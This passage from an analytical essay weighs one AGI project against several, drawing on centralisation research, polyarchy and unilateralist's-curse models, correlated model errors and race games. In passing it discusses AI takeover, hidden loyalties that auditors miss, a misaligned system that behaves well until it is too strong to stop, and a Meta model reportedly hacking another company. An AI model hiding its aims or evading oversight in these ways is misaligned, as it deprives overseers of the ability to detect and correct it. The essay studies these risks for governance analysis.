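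Without such help, the industry might shrink to one or two firms before anyone knows which firms deserve trust. Frazier put OpenAI's share of the market for consumer AI services at about 60% in January 2026. A financial crash could speed up this consolidation. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a collapse like those that followed railway booms could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The company that survived would be the one with the most cash during the crash, which is little evidence of how careful it is.

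### One Western project or several

Hadshar and Davidson compare one project with several in unusual detail, although they call their work a rough research note. They ask how merging all Western AGI development into one project would affect racing, information security and power.

A merger would end the race between Western companies, but the benefit may be smaller than it first appears. Teams inside one project can still compete with each other, and regulation could calm a race between separate companies. Competition can also raise standards, because it gives companies a reason to scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer. A merger should therefore be compared with well-regulated competition as well as with a reckless race.

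Merging the Western projects could ease the race with China or make it worse. Hadshar and Davidson expect the United States to race less if its lead is longer. Pooling all Western computing power in one project might lengthen that lead by speeding up development at first, which could allow the United States to go slower later, when the danger is greatest. But China might respond by merging its own projects, perhaps more efficiently. If each merger brought AGI forward by six months, the American lead would stay the same and everyone would have six months less to prepare.

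The American project could also be slower than expected, because it would be more bureaucratic and might produce fewer new ideas. China might try to delay it, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A government that had justified the merger as the way to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

Security is similarly uncertain. A merger would leave thieves one target instead of several, but they would concentrate their efforts on it. Hadshar and Davidson add that the merged project would have better access to the government's expertise, though attacks might come sooner. Some weaknesses grow with the number of employees and buildings, so a very large project could be more exposed than several smaller ones put together. The government could also provide or require strong security at separate companies.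 Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger is more likely to stop ordinary thieves than to stop China, which has the resources and a strong motive to keep trying.

They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Good design could limit the effect, for instance by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models or by banning the project from political lobbying. But a company with competitors sells access to its AI because it would otherwise lose business, while a single project would do so only as a matter of policy, which it could change once it was powerful enough.

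Hadshar and Davidson's overall view is that nobody should be confident that centralisation would be good. Their tentative best guess is that it would do more harm than good, because the concentration of power would be extreme and the benefits probably modest. They list several ways they could be mistaken:

- The government might be able to secure one project but not several.
- Regulation might fail to slow a race between Western companies, since the field is young and good rules are hard to write.
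- China might lack the chips to respond to an American merger.
- Someone might design a single project with checks that its leaders could not evade.
- AI takeover or the spread of extremely dangerous technology might be a bigger risk than they think, compared with the abuse of power.

Whether a merger is worthwhile could depend on how likely misaligned AI is to cause a catastrophe. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance below 10%, which is lower than many researchers' estimates. Suppose a merger would cut that risk by a tenth but add two percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the risk from misalignment is 10%, the merger removes one point of risk and adds two, so it is a mistake. If the risk is 50%, the merger removes five points and still adds two, so it is worthwhile. Two people who agree on a merger's effects could therefore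 disagree about whether to support it because they estimate the risk from misalignment differently.

Hadshar and Davidson are not convinced that a merger will happen anyway, which some supporters give as a reason to start early and do it well. Rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs. Governments can get involved through contracts and partnerships without merging the companies. Outside oversight, or a duty to share slightly older models with competitors, could stop the leader from gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

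In 2024, Hadshar and Davidson thought it fairly feasible to regulate the worst effects of racing between Western companies, but the accord of September 2026 left the companies to police themselves. This weakens the case for several projects. It doesn't help the case for a merger much either, since the same government would have to supervise the merged project. Hadshar and Davidson had already noted that good versions of both arrangements depend on the US government doing its job well. They also think the gap between a good and a bad version of either arrangement is larger than the gap between one project and several.

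### Access, choice and different values

Some supporters of having several teams expect it to bring benefits as well as prevent harm. If developers compete for customers, more people should get access to powerful AI, and sooner. Competition also lets customers bargain. A hospital that dislikes a supplier's price, privacy terms or safety record can threaten to leave. Frazier suggests that business customers may choose an equally capable version of ChatGPT over xAI's Grok because they consider Grok riskier.

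People outside the leading countries have particular reason to worry about access to AI. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists' views, warned that concentrating AI resources in the rich countries of the global north would leave the global south unable to react as fast. Having several teams in California would let an African government choose between suppliers, but they would all be subject to the same foreign government, so it would have little more influence over AI than if there were only one team.

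Zuckerberg makes the broadest case for access. He argues that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people want different things and any system has to put some values ahead of others. He would rather give each person an AI agent that pursues that person's goals, so that people and institutions keep each other in check. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. Likewise, he argues that widely available AI would help people find and fix computer security weaknesses before criminals exploited them.

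The lawyer example depends on everyone having an equally good lawyer. Under Zuckerberg's plan, people would get a free version and could bid for more computing power in an auction, so a rich litigant would still have the better lawyer. The security argument depends on defence keeping up with attack. That may be possible for software, where one fix can protect millions of machines, but it is less clear for biology, because a vaccine takes far longer to distribute than a software update. Zuckerberg acknowledges the biological risk and would respond by controlling dangerous materials and speeding up the development of cures.

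His proposal also suits his company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Meta has long released AI models for anyone to use but has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have not taken the same approach. A company that is behind gains if people come to see the leaders' secrecy as dangerous. The essay opposes policies that would slow American releases and defends training one model on another's outputs, which helps companies that are behind catch up. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, pointed out that the essay appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company.

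Meta did follow the essay with some action. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that the company was releasing the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, so others can run and modify it on their own computers. Zuckerberg also wrote that Meta's independent directors would approve its safety criteria and check each release against them. He promised future agents whose data not even Meta could see, but Axios noted that Meta's current policies let it train its AI on nearly every interaction.

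A commercial motive does not make the argument wrong, but the plan has a weakness. If billions of people used personal agents running on Meta's computers, access would be wide, but one company would still have control. It could change how every agent behaved or cut off any user. People would be better protected if they could move to a rival or run a model themselves. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) therefore puts competition between developers first and treats openly released models as an additional safeguard. He also wants people to use different developers' AIs to check each other.

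Platformer, a technology newsletter, criticised Zuckerberg for treating monopoly as the danger when recent incidents had raised the question of whether companies could control their AI at all. He does discuss control, but he expects the market to solve much of the problem. He reasons that people will adopt agents only if they trust them, so if billions of people use and scrutinise them, alignment to individuals' interests must have been solved. This doesn't follow, because people can trust a product that has a hidden fault. The experiments on secret loyalties suggest that even trained auditors may miss one. That autumn, according to Common Dreams, Meta's own chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people might lose control of self-improving AI and said that a good outcome would probably require the whole industry to change course.

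### Rivals may collude, or one may pull ahead

Even if several teams reach AGI together, they may not stay independent. Three companies can make a secret deal far more easily than three hundred. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* imagined the three largest AI corporations selling their data to a government, which then used it for surveillance. The companies would still compete for customers, but none would protect the public from the arrangement. An elected leader planning to stay in power might need the help of only one company, and could offer the others contracts in return for their silence.

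Laws against collusion help, but they can also obstruct useful cooperation. Companies that want to slow down together have to discuss their plans, and an agreement to delay new products for safety looks much like an agreement to limit competition. Outsiders would need to know what the companies had agreed to and be able to challenge it.

The other danger is that one team pulls ahead. The leaders were close in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his weekly newsletter, *AI #195*, that OpenAI's newest model matched Anthropic's on one broad index of ability and trailed by three points on another. But a close race can end suddenly if AI starts to improve itself quickly. Rendall and colleagues also note that, in a competition, those who do not make power a priority tend to lose influence to those who do, which could lead to catastrophe even with aligned systems.

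Zuckerberg recognises this problem. A laboratory that refuses to let its AI work on improving itself will fall behind, he writes, but a self-improving system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. If nobody else had the improvement, a system running on 1% of the world's computing power would roughly match everyone else combined. He proposes that companies devote most of their computing power to people's own goals and a minority to self-improvement. But if 90% served people at the old efficiency while the other 10% became 100 times as efficient, the self-improving system would have about eleven times as much effective computing power as the public. The plan works only if improvements reach the public almost as soon as the AI discovers them.

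Rivals may be able to hold out against a leader. Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation, argues that they need only enough ability to resist, which usually takes less time to acquire than the ability to dominate. A country can deter an invasion without having the world's best air force. The argument holds where defence is about as easy as attack. But being able to retaliate or recover may not be enough where a single successful attack could be catastrophic, as with an engineered pandemic.

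Naam considers concentrated power the greatest risk, but says he would reconsider if he believed that one AI model could pose a material risk of extinction by itself. In that case, rivals would offer little protection, and more teams would mean more chances for someone to build such a model.

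## When independent teams correct errors and when they multiply them

Naam concedes that more teams would mean more chances to build a fatal model. This relates to an old problem about organisations. Everyone who judges a risky project sometimes gets it wrong, and adding more judges can filter out mistakes or let more of them through, depending largely on whether one approval is enough to go ahead.

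### One approval or all of them

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of arranging fallible decision-makers. In a polyarchy, any unit can accept a project alone, and a project that one unit rejects can go to the next. In a hierarchy, every level must approve the project. If two units each independently accept a given project with probability p, the polyarchy accepts it with probability 1 − (1 − p)² and the hierarchy with probability p². The polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

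The polyarchy and the hierarchy produce different outcomes only for projects the units disagree about. So the polyarchy is better if those projects are worth having on average, and otherwise the hierarchy is better.

Now suppose the projects are AI systems and the units are two developers, each of which independently approves 90% of safe systems and 10% of dangerous ones. They will disagree on 18% of safe systems and 18% of dangerous ones, so whether one approval should be enough depends on how many systems are dangerous and how much harm they do. If a dangerous system does a thousand times as much harm as a safe one does good, requiring both developers to approve is better unless fewer than about one system in a thousand is dangerous.

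With five developers, the number of approvals needed makes an enormous difference:

| Approvals needed out of five | Chance that a dangerous system goes ahead | Chance that a safe system does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A single developer would make each error 10% of the time. Five developers who vote and obey the majority would make each error less than 1% of the time. But an open race works like the top row of the table, where one approval is enough, because nobody needs a competitor's approval to release a model. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) examines the cases in between to find the level of agreement that best balances the two errors. The best level depends on how much harm each error does. For a system that might kill everyone, it would be well down the table,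 where more developers must agree.

Developers who can act alone could compensate by being stricter. In the 1985 model, each firm in a polyarchy should set a higher bar than each level of a hierarchy, because nobody will recheck its decision and another firm has already rejected some of the projects it sees. Sah and Stiglitz let firms adjust their standards this way in an example with equal gains and losses, and the polyarchy did better than the hierarchy if most projects were bad. With fixed standards, a worse set of projects had favored the hierarchy.

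That is encouraging for people who want several teams, but AI developers meet the conditions poorly, and the losses may be far larger than the gains. Each firm in the model also sets the standard that suits itself, and nobody is responsible for the combined result. The firms also cannot tell a new project from one that another firm has rejected unless somebody pays to label the rejects. Similarly, if a developer quietly abandons a dangerous training method, its rivals may try it without knowing the danger.

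A single developer has a different weakness in that its judgement may change over time. *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) found that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is more centralised. An error rate of 10% under one chief executive could become 40% under the next, with no other developer to compensate.

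### The most optimistic team decides

Rendall and colleagues' point about the least cautious developer comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). In its model, N people all want what is best for everyone. Each estimates the value of some action, with a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the action is harmful and each person has a probability p of thinking it beneficial, the chance that somebody does it is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

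For example, suppose the action's true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One person would go ahead 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards acting. The average estimate is accurate, but the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. Auctions have the same problem, since the winner tends to be the bidder who most overvalued the item.

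The harm is greatest when nobody can reverse the action. Many landowners could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and in 1859 Thomas Austin did. He imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm, and their descendants ruined huge areas of farmland. Another of the paper's cases is closer to AI. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might make a bomb possible and resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on one and told his colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat.

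Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people pool their information, vote, or follow existing laws that stop anyone acting alone. If they cannot communicate, each can ask what the action would be worth supposing that everyone else had decided against it. In one version of the model, each person in a group of two should then act only if their own estimate of its value is above 0.54, and in a group of four only if it is above 1. So a developer that thinks its system is only slightly safer than it needs to be should hold it back, and should require a larger margin of safety the more competitors it has. The model leaves out any reward for being first, which would encourage developers to release.

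The curse also works in reverse when one party can block something that needs everyone's cooperation, such as a pause in AI development. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of recognising that a particular pause is worthwhile, five developers will all agree to it 59% of the time, and ten will all agree only 35% of the time. Adding developers therefore makes a pause harder to agree on, as well as making it more likely that one of them will go ahead alone.

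The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history favours people who acted alone. Bostrom and colleagues had already conceded much of this. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies were often so deferential that a bias towards acting did some good.

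One team can leak a document or release an AI alone, so having more teams makes both more likely. The public is more likely to hear about evidence that a common training method is dangerous if five laboratories could find it than if only one could. The objection is right about warnings but much weaker for superintelligence, because most of history's mavericks could do only limited damage when they were wrong.

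### When the teams make the same mistakes

Teams can also inspect each other's systems. If each of five teams independently has a 50% chance of missing a given flaw, all five will miss it only about 3% of the time. Having several teams helps here because only one has to find the flaw, provided the teams have real access to the system and somebody acts on what they find.

All these figures assume that one team's mistakes are unrelated to another's. Developers hire from the same universities, read the same papers and train their systems in similar ways, so some of their errors will be correlated. To see the effect, imagine that in some share of cases all five teams reach the same verdict for the same reason, and that in the rest they judge independently:

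| Share of cases with a common verdict | At least one of five wrongly approves | All five wrongly approve | All five miss the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41% | 0.001% | 3% |
| 25% | 33% | 2.5% | 15% |
| 50% | 25% | 5% | 27% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 50% |

Shared error makes the unilateralist's curse milder, because five teams that think alike are effectively one team, but it weakens the safeguards faster. If a quarter of verdicts are common to all the teams, the chance that all five miss the flaw rises from 3% to 15%, while the chance that at least one wrongly approves falls only from 41% to 33%. A rule that all five must approve weakens most, going from one failure in 100,000 cases to one in 40.

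Software engineers once hoped to make programs safer by having separate people write several versions and letting the versions vote. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. In a million tests, each program got more than 99% right and six never failed. But several programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and in some cases eight failed together. The students also named mostly the same parts of the problem as the hardest.

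*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) gives another reason why versions fail together. They all follow one specification, and people with similar training tend to misread its unclear parts in the same way. Developers who mean different things by "aligned" would at least avoid this problem, but they would not agree on what to check. The same paper cites later work by Hatton showing that several versions can still be worth having when their failures are related. The table supports this, since missing a flaw 27% of the time is much better than missing it half the time.

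AI models share errors too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Part of the gap arises because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But the more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even when different companies had built them.

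Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each chose a language model at random, used it to rank applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, an applicant would have had a 0.3% chance of being rejected by all 20. In the simulation, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, though some of them may have been poor candidates by any standard.

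Other tasks give similar results. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Campos tested code from twelve models on 224 problems and found that the programs did not fail independently. Programs from the same model were very similar, and mixing models helped only partly.

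None of these tasks involves deciding whether to release a superintelligence, and people still make those decisions. But developers increasingly use AI to check AI. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes grow more similar as they improve, and warned that this is happening as their faults become harder for people to see. Five companies could each check their systems with a different model and still miss nearly the same faults.

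The teams therefore need different methods, which a larger number of teams does not guarantee. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) is about groups of AI agents, but one of its examples comes from human science. For decades most doctors thought that stomach acid caused ulcers, and an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept pursuing the idea, and in 1984 others produced decisive evidence that bacteria were responsible. Several AGI companies that all copied the leader would have no such dissenters. A single project could protect its dissenters by funding rival internal groups, although its director could also close those groups down.

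### One aligned AGI in ten

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft paper on what they call the "polarity problem", apply similar reasoning to the AI systems themselves. They consider a case in which each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one AGI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If many AGIs coexist, about a tenth will be on humanity's side, and people may survive with their help. Humans might also join a coalition, as small states do, even if most AGIs do not share their values.

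Critics of this view compare each new AGI project to drawing a ball from an urn, an image borrowed from Bostrom. Some balls are aligned systems and some are misaligned. If one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the sensible policy is to start as few projects as possible, inspect each one carefully, and use any aligned system to make later ones more likely to be aligned before starting another.

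Both sides can use the same probabilities and reach opposite conclusions. The table shows humanity's chance of a good outcome:

| Chance that each AGI is aligned | One AGI | Five AGIs, if one aligned AGI protects everyone | Five AGIs, if one misaligned AGI ruins everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.999% | 59% |

Better alignment methods do not settle the dispute. Even if each system has a 90% chance of being aligned, building five systems instead of one lowers the chance of a good outcome from 90% to 59% if a single misaligned system is enough to ruin everyone.

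Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein take a position between the last two columns. They say that humanity can survive if a "critical mass" of the AGIs are aligned, so the odds depend on how large that mass must be. If there are 100 AGIs, each with an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least five are aligned is about 98%. If protecting people takes twenty, the chance is only about 0.2%, and a single AGI with a 10% chance of being aligned would be much safer. A large population can therefore make either survival or disaster nearly certain, depending on how many aligned systems are needed.

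The urn's supporters expect the critical mass to be large because they think destruction is easier than protection. People are easy to kill and cannot be brought back. A hostile system might not need to kill many, since threatening a few powerful people and their families could be enough to gain control. An aligned AGI that arrives three months before a misaligned one may be unable to build a good defence in that time, except perhaps by stopping the other project, which would amount to centralisation.

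In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model, the first AGI wipes out its rivals if it can prepare an attack before the second AGI arrives and prepares a defence. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes three, and the second system is 15 days behind, both almost certainly survive. If an attack takes six days and the second system is 60 days behind, the first wins. They think attackers probably have the advantage in computer security when both sides invest little, because an attacker needs only one weakness while a defender has to find them all. With enough investment, a defender might find nearly every weakness and gain the advantage.

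Even if several AGIs survive together, the people living among them may not. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer several AGIs, but they admit that humanity could become a casualty of long wars between AI systems, and that if such wars are likely enough, relying on a single AGI might be safer.

People who favour several projects can also reply to the urn argument that one good project can help the rest. It might find an alignment method that works for everyone, or produce convincing evidence that standard training creates AI that seeks power. Later draws from the urn would then have better odds. This requires the good project to share valuable secrets with its competitors, and the competitors to use them. A lone project could also make such discoveries, but if it didn't, no other project would be trying to.

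In the urn argument, each project is a draw, but so is each new generation of models. If each generation carries a 5% risk, one developer that builds three generations runs a total risk of 14%, while five developers that each build three run a risk of 54%. A single developer that builds fifteen generations also runs a 54% risk. A single project reduces the danger only if it builds fewer dangerous systems than several projects would, so the case for having one depends on whether that developer would stop building them.

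Both arguments also assume that each AGI's chance of being aligned is independent of the others'. But if every developer relies on the same method, there may instead be a 10% chance that the method works. Either all the systems will then be aligned or none will, and building more of them won't change that 10% chance.

### Mistakes that allow a second attempt

The effects of extra approvers and extra inspectors can go into one rough calculation. Let p be the chance that a team wrongly releases a dangerous system, m the chance that a team misses the flaw afterwards, and r the share of errors that nobody can reverse even if they notice them. With N independent teams, the chance of lasting harm is:

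[1 − (1 − p)^N] × [r + (1 − r)m^N]

Adding teams makes an error more likely, because any of them can make it. It also makes a reversible error less likely to cause lasting harm, because any of them can catch it. Suppose each team independently has a 10% chance of making an error and a 50% chance of missing it once it is made. If every error is reversible, the chance of lasting harm is 5% with one team and 1.3% with five. If no error is reversible, it is 10% with one team and 41% with five. With these probabilities, five teams are safer than one only if fewer than about 11% of errors are irreversible.

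Shared mistakes reduce even that advantage. If all the teams share a quarter of their verdicts, five teams are barely safer than one when every error is reversible. If they share half, the risk is higher with five, at 6.8% against 5% with one. The exact numbers come from invented inputs, but it doesn't depend on those inputs that more teams help when errors are visible and reversible and do harm when errors are neither.

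A chatbot that gives bad medical advice is a visible and reversible error. Users complain, rivals advertise the failure, and the company withdraws the model, though some patients may already have been harmed. Publishing the weights of a model that can help design a pathogen may also be a visible error, but nobody can recall the copies. Other developers can learn from the disaster if they survive it. A hidden loyalty in a model can be removed, but only if some team has a method that finds it. The worst case is a misaligned system that behaves well until it is too strong to stop. Competitors using the same tests would all pass it and notice the mistake too late to correct it.

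In the calculation, every team can both make the error and catch it, but different teams could do these two jobs. One developer examined by five independent teams would have a 0.3% chance of causing lasting harm through reversible errors, compared with 1.3% for five developers who examine each other. The single developer's chance of an irreversible error would still be 10%, unless the examining teams could block a release.

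The balance may also change as AI improves. While systems are weak, most of their failures leave time to repair the damage, and several teams can learn from each other's mistakes. That stops being true once a single system could threaten everyone's survival, and Naam said he would reconsider in that case.

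## What economic models say happens as teams are added

A team with rivals may take less care than a team without them, so adding teams can change each team's chance of making a mistake, which we have treated as fixed so far. Economists study this by treating the race as a game. They specify what each team can do and what it stands to gain or lose, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own. Most of the inputs are invented, so whether risk rises or falls, and why, is more trustworthy than any particular percentage.

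### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) that much of the later work draws on. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI. If that team chose safety level s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

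A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The other parameter, μ, measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, the teams are about equally able, and cutting safety is the main way to get ahead.

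Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the strongest team is ahead of the second by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the second team to overtake it. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by dropping its own safety below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as

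s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity between teams, or total safety if Δ is at least as large as e. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, its AI has only a 30% chance of working. Halving the enmity doubles that chance to 60%.

This supports the case for a single winner, since a longer lead makes the leader safer. Adding teams shortens the lead, because the top two teams are usually closer together when there are five teams than when there are only two. With n teams, the average gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1). If μ and e are both 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

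Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know nobody's, not even their own. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams (μ = 2, e = 1) | Five teams (μ = 2, e = 1) | Two teams (μ = 6, e = 0.5) | Five teams (μ = 6, e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
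| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

In the top and bottom rows, adding teams usually makes disaster more likely and never makes it less likely. In the middle row, where each team knows only its own strength, adding teams can make disaster less likely when ability matters a great deal. A strong team then expects to win without taking risks, so only weak teams cut safety, and the winner is less likely to be weak with five teams than with two. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two once μ is above about 3.8.

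In this model, a team with no rivals would choose total safety because it would gain nothing by hurrying. This result assumes that any team can make its AI perfectly safe by giving up enough speed. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can build superintelligence safely with present methods, that assumption is false, and having only one team would not ensure safety.

In the derivation, e is the second team's enmity, or how much it would mind losing to the leader. If that enmity is low, the leader can be careful. A developer that announced plans to cut off its rivals' chips would raise their enmity and so reduce the time it could safely spend on precautions, even if its own intentions were good. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity through trust, shared discoveries and joint projects.

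Sharing the prize has a similar effect. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by every developer to give away a fraction of any enormous profits. With five teams, μ = 2, e = 1 and full knowledge of each other, if the winner will give away half its prize and the teams consider the money going to good causes 40% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625 and the risk of disaster from 67% to 52%. A promise to give away everything would remove the risk. But a winner with a decisive strategic advantage might be strong enough to break the promise, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge.

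### Why few teams may enter

The number of teams need not be something a government chooses. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, asked which teams would bother to compete if all of them had to pay for their research and only the winner received a prize, worth 1. A team that spends x on research effort wins with probability

a × x / (b + total effort by all teams).

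Here a is the team's best possible chance of success, b is the difficulty of the research, and c is the team's cost per unit of effort. The team wants the highest chance of winning it can get without expecting to lose money, so it increases its effort to a/c − b. Naudé and Dimitri call this number the team's competition coefficient.

Only the team with the highest coefficient competes, unless several teams tie for the highest. If one team's coefficient is 7 and another's is 5, the first will push total effort up to 7. At that level the second team would lose money on every unit of effort it added, so it stays out. Naudé and Dimitri concluded that the race would never have many serious entrants, and counted perhaps half a dozen in 2018.

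The result changes if the stronger team wants profit more than victory, because holding back effort to protect its profits can let a less able but more determined rival into the race. In one example, both teams have b = 1 and c = 0.1, while a is 0.8 for the stronger team and 0.6 for the weaker. If the stronger team is determined to win, it supplies 7 units of effort, keeps its rival out and has a 70% chance of succeeding. If it maximises profit instead, it supplies only 1.5 units. The weaker team then enters with 3.5 units and has a 35% chance of winning, compared with 20% for the stronger team.

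Several companies are still competing in 2026. In the model, this could happen if the leading company puts profit ahead of victory. Near equality between the companies would not explain it, because even a slightly higher coefficient keeps the others out. Coming second may also be worth something. Naudé and Dimitri found that a second prize, such as income from an advanced AI that falls short of AGI, leads teams to invest more and makes AGI more likely to arrive. This complicates the case for sharing the prize, because a reward for losing weakens the temptation to cut safety but also draws more money into the race. Their model can't show which effect is larger, because its teams choose how much to spend but make no separate choice about safety.

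### Racing for a prize with negative value

In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI destroys everyone. When a fixed pool of money and chips is divided among more firms, they put more of the total into speed, and AGI is more likely to be fatal when it arrives.

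They also found that once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value of building AGI turns from positive to negative for the firm that builds it, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in an interview published by her university, UChicago Harris (2026), that a firm suffers the catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose, for example, that two equally matched companies could each build AGI, with a 40% chance of a catastrophe in which both lose 30. If there is no catastrophe, the company that builds AGI first gains 10.

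| | The rival races | The rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Race | −9 | −6 |
| Stay out | −12 | 0 |

When both companies race, each has half of a 60% chance of gaining 10, which is worth 3, and an expected loss of 12 from the catastrophe. Each company does better to race if its rival races and to stay out if its rival stays out. Both outcomes are therefore stable, and the companies end up in the bad one, where both race, if each expects the other to race.

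A worse catastrophe does not deter a company that is sure its rival will race. If the cost were 300 instead of 30, racing would be worth −117 and staying out −120, which still favours racing by 3. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the cancellation effect. The shared loss lowers the payoffs from racing and staying out by the same amount, so it does not affect the choice between them. Tan concludes that a larger possible catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which companies deploy AI at an expected loss, because it lowers the payoff from deployment without making companies less willing to deploy.

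Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which restraint becomes stable once the expected loss from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. Both results are consistent with the table. Abraham and colleagues describe players who have not started racing, so the right-hand column is still possible for them. Tan describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate.

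The cancellation also requires a company's decision to have no effect on the danger. Suppose the rival would be slightly more careful without a competitor, so that the chance of catastrophe falls from 40% to 35% when the company stays out. If a catastrophe costs C, staying out is worth −0.35C and racing is worth 3 − 0.4C, so staying out is better whenever C is above 60. If a catastrophe would destroy the company and kill everyone in it, even a small reduction in the danger could justify dropping out.

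In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals slow down when one firm makes a credible commitment to go slower. They also find that a publicly supported project that put safety first could lower the risk in some conditions, even though it adds a competitor. Whether another team raises or lowers the risk therefore depends partly on how careful that team is.

In their model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number of firms, it also makes AGI less likely to be fatal, because the firms put enough of the extra resources into safety. Above that number, it makes a fatal result more likely. Restricting chips could therefore increase the danger in an industry with very few developers. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This is close to what advocates of a single winner want, though it would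 also suit an industry of two or three firms.

### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else

Competition can also make firms too cautious. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI system immediately or test it for a period first. In the model, release shows whether a system is safe, and a firm withdraws an unsafe one before it does further harm. The paper compares the competitors' choices with those that would maximise the firms' combined profits.

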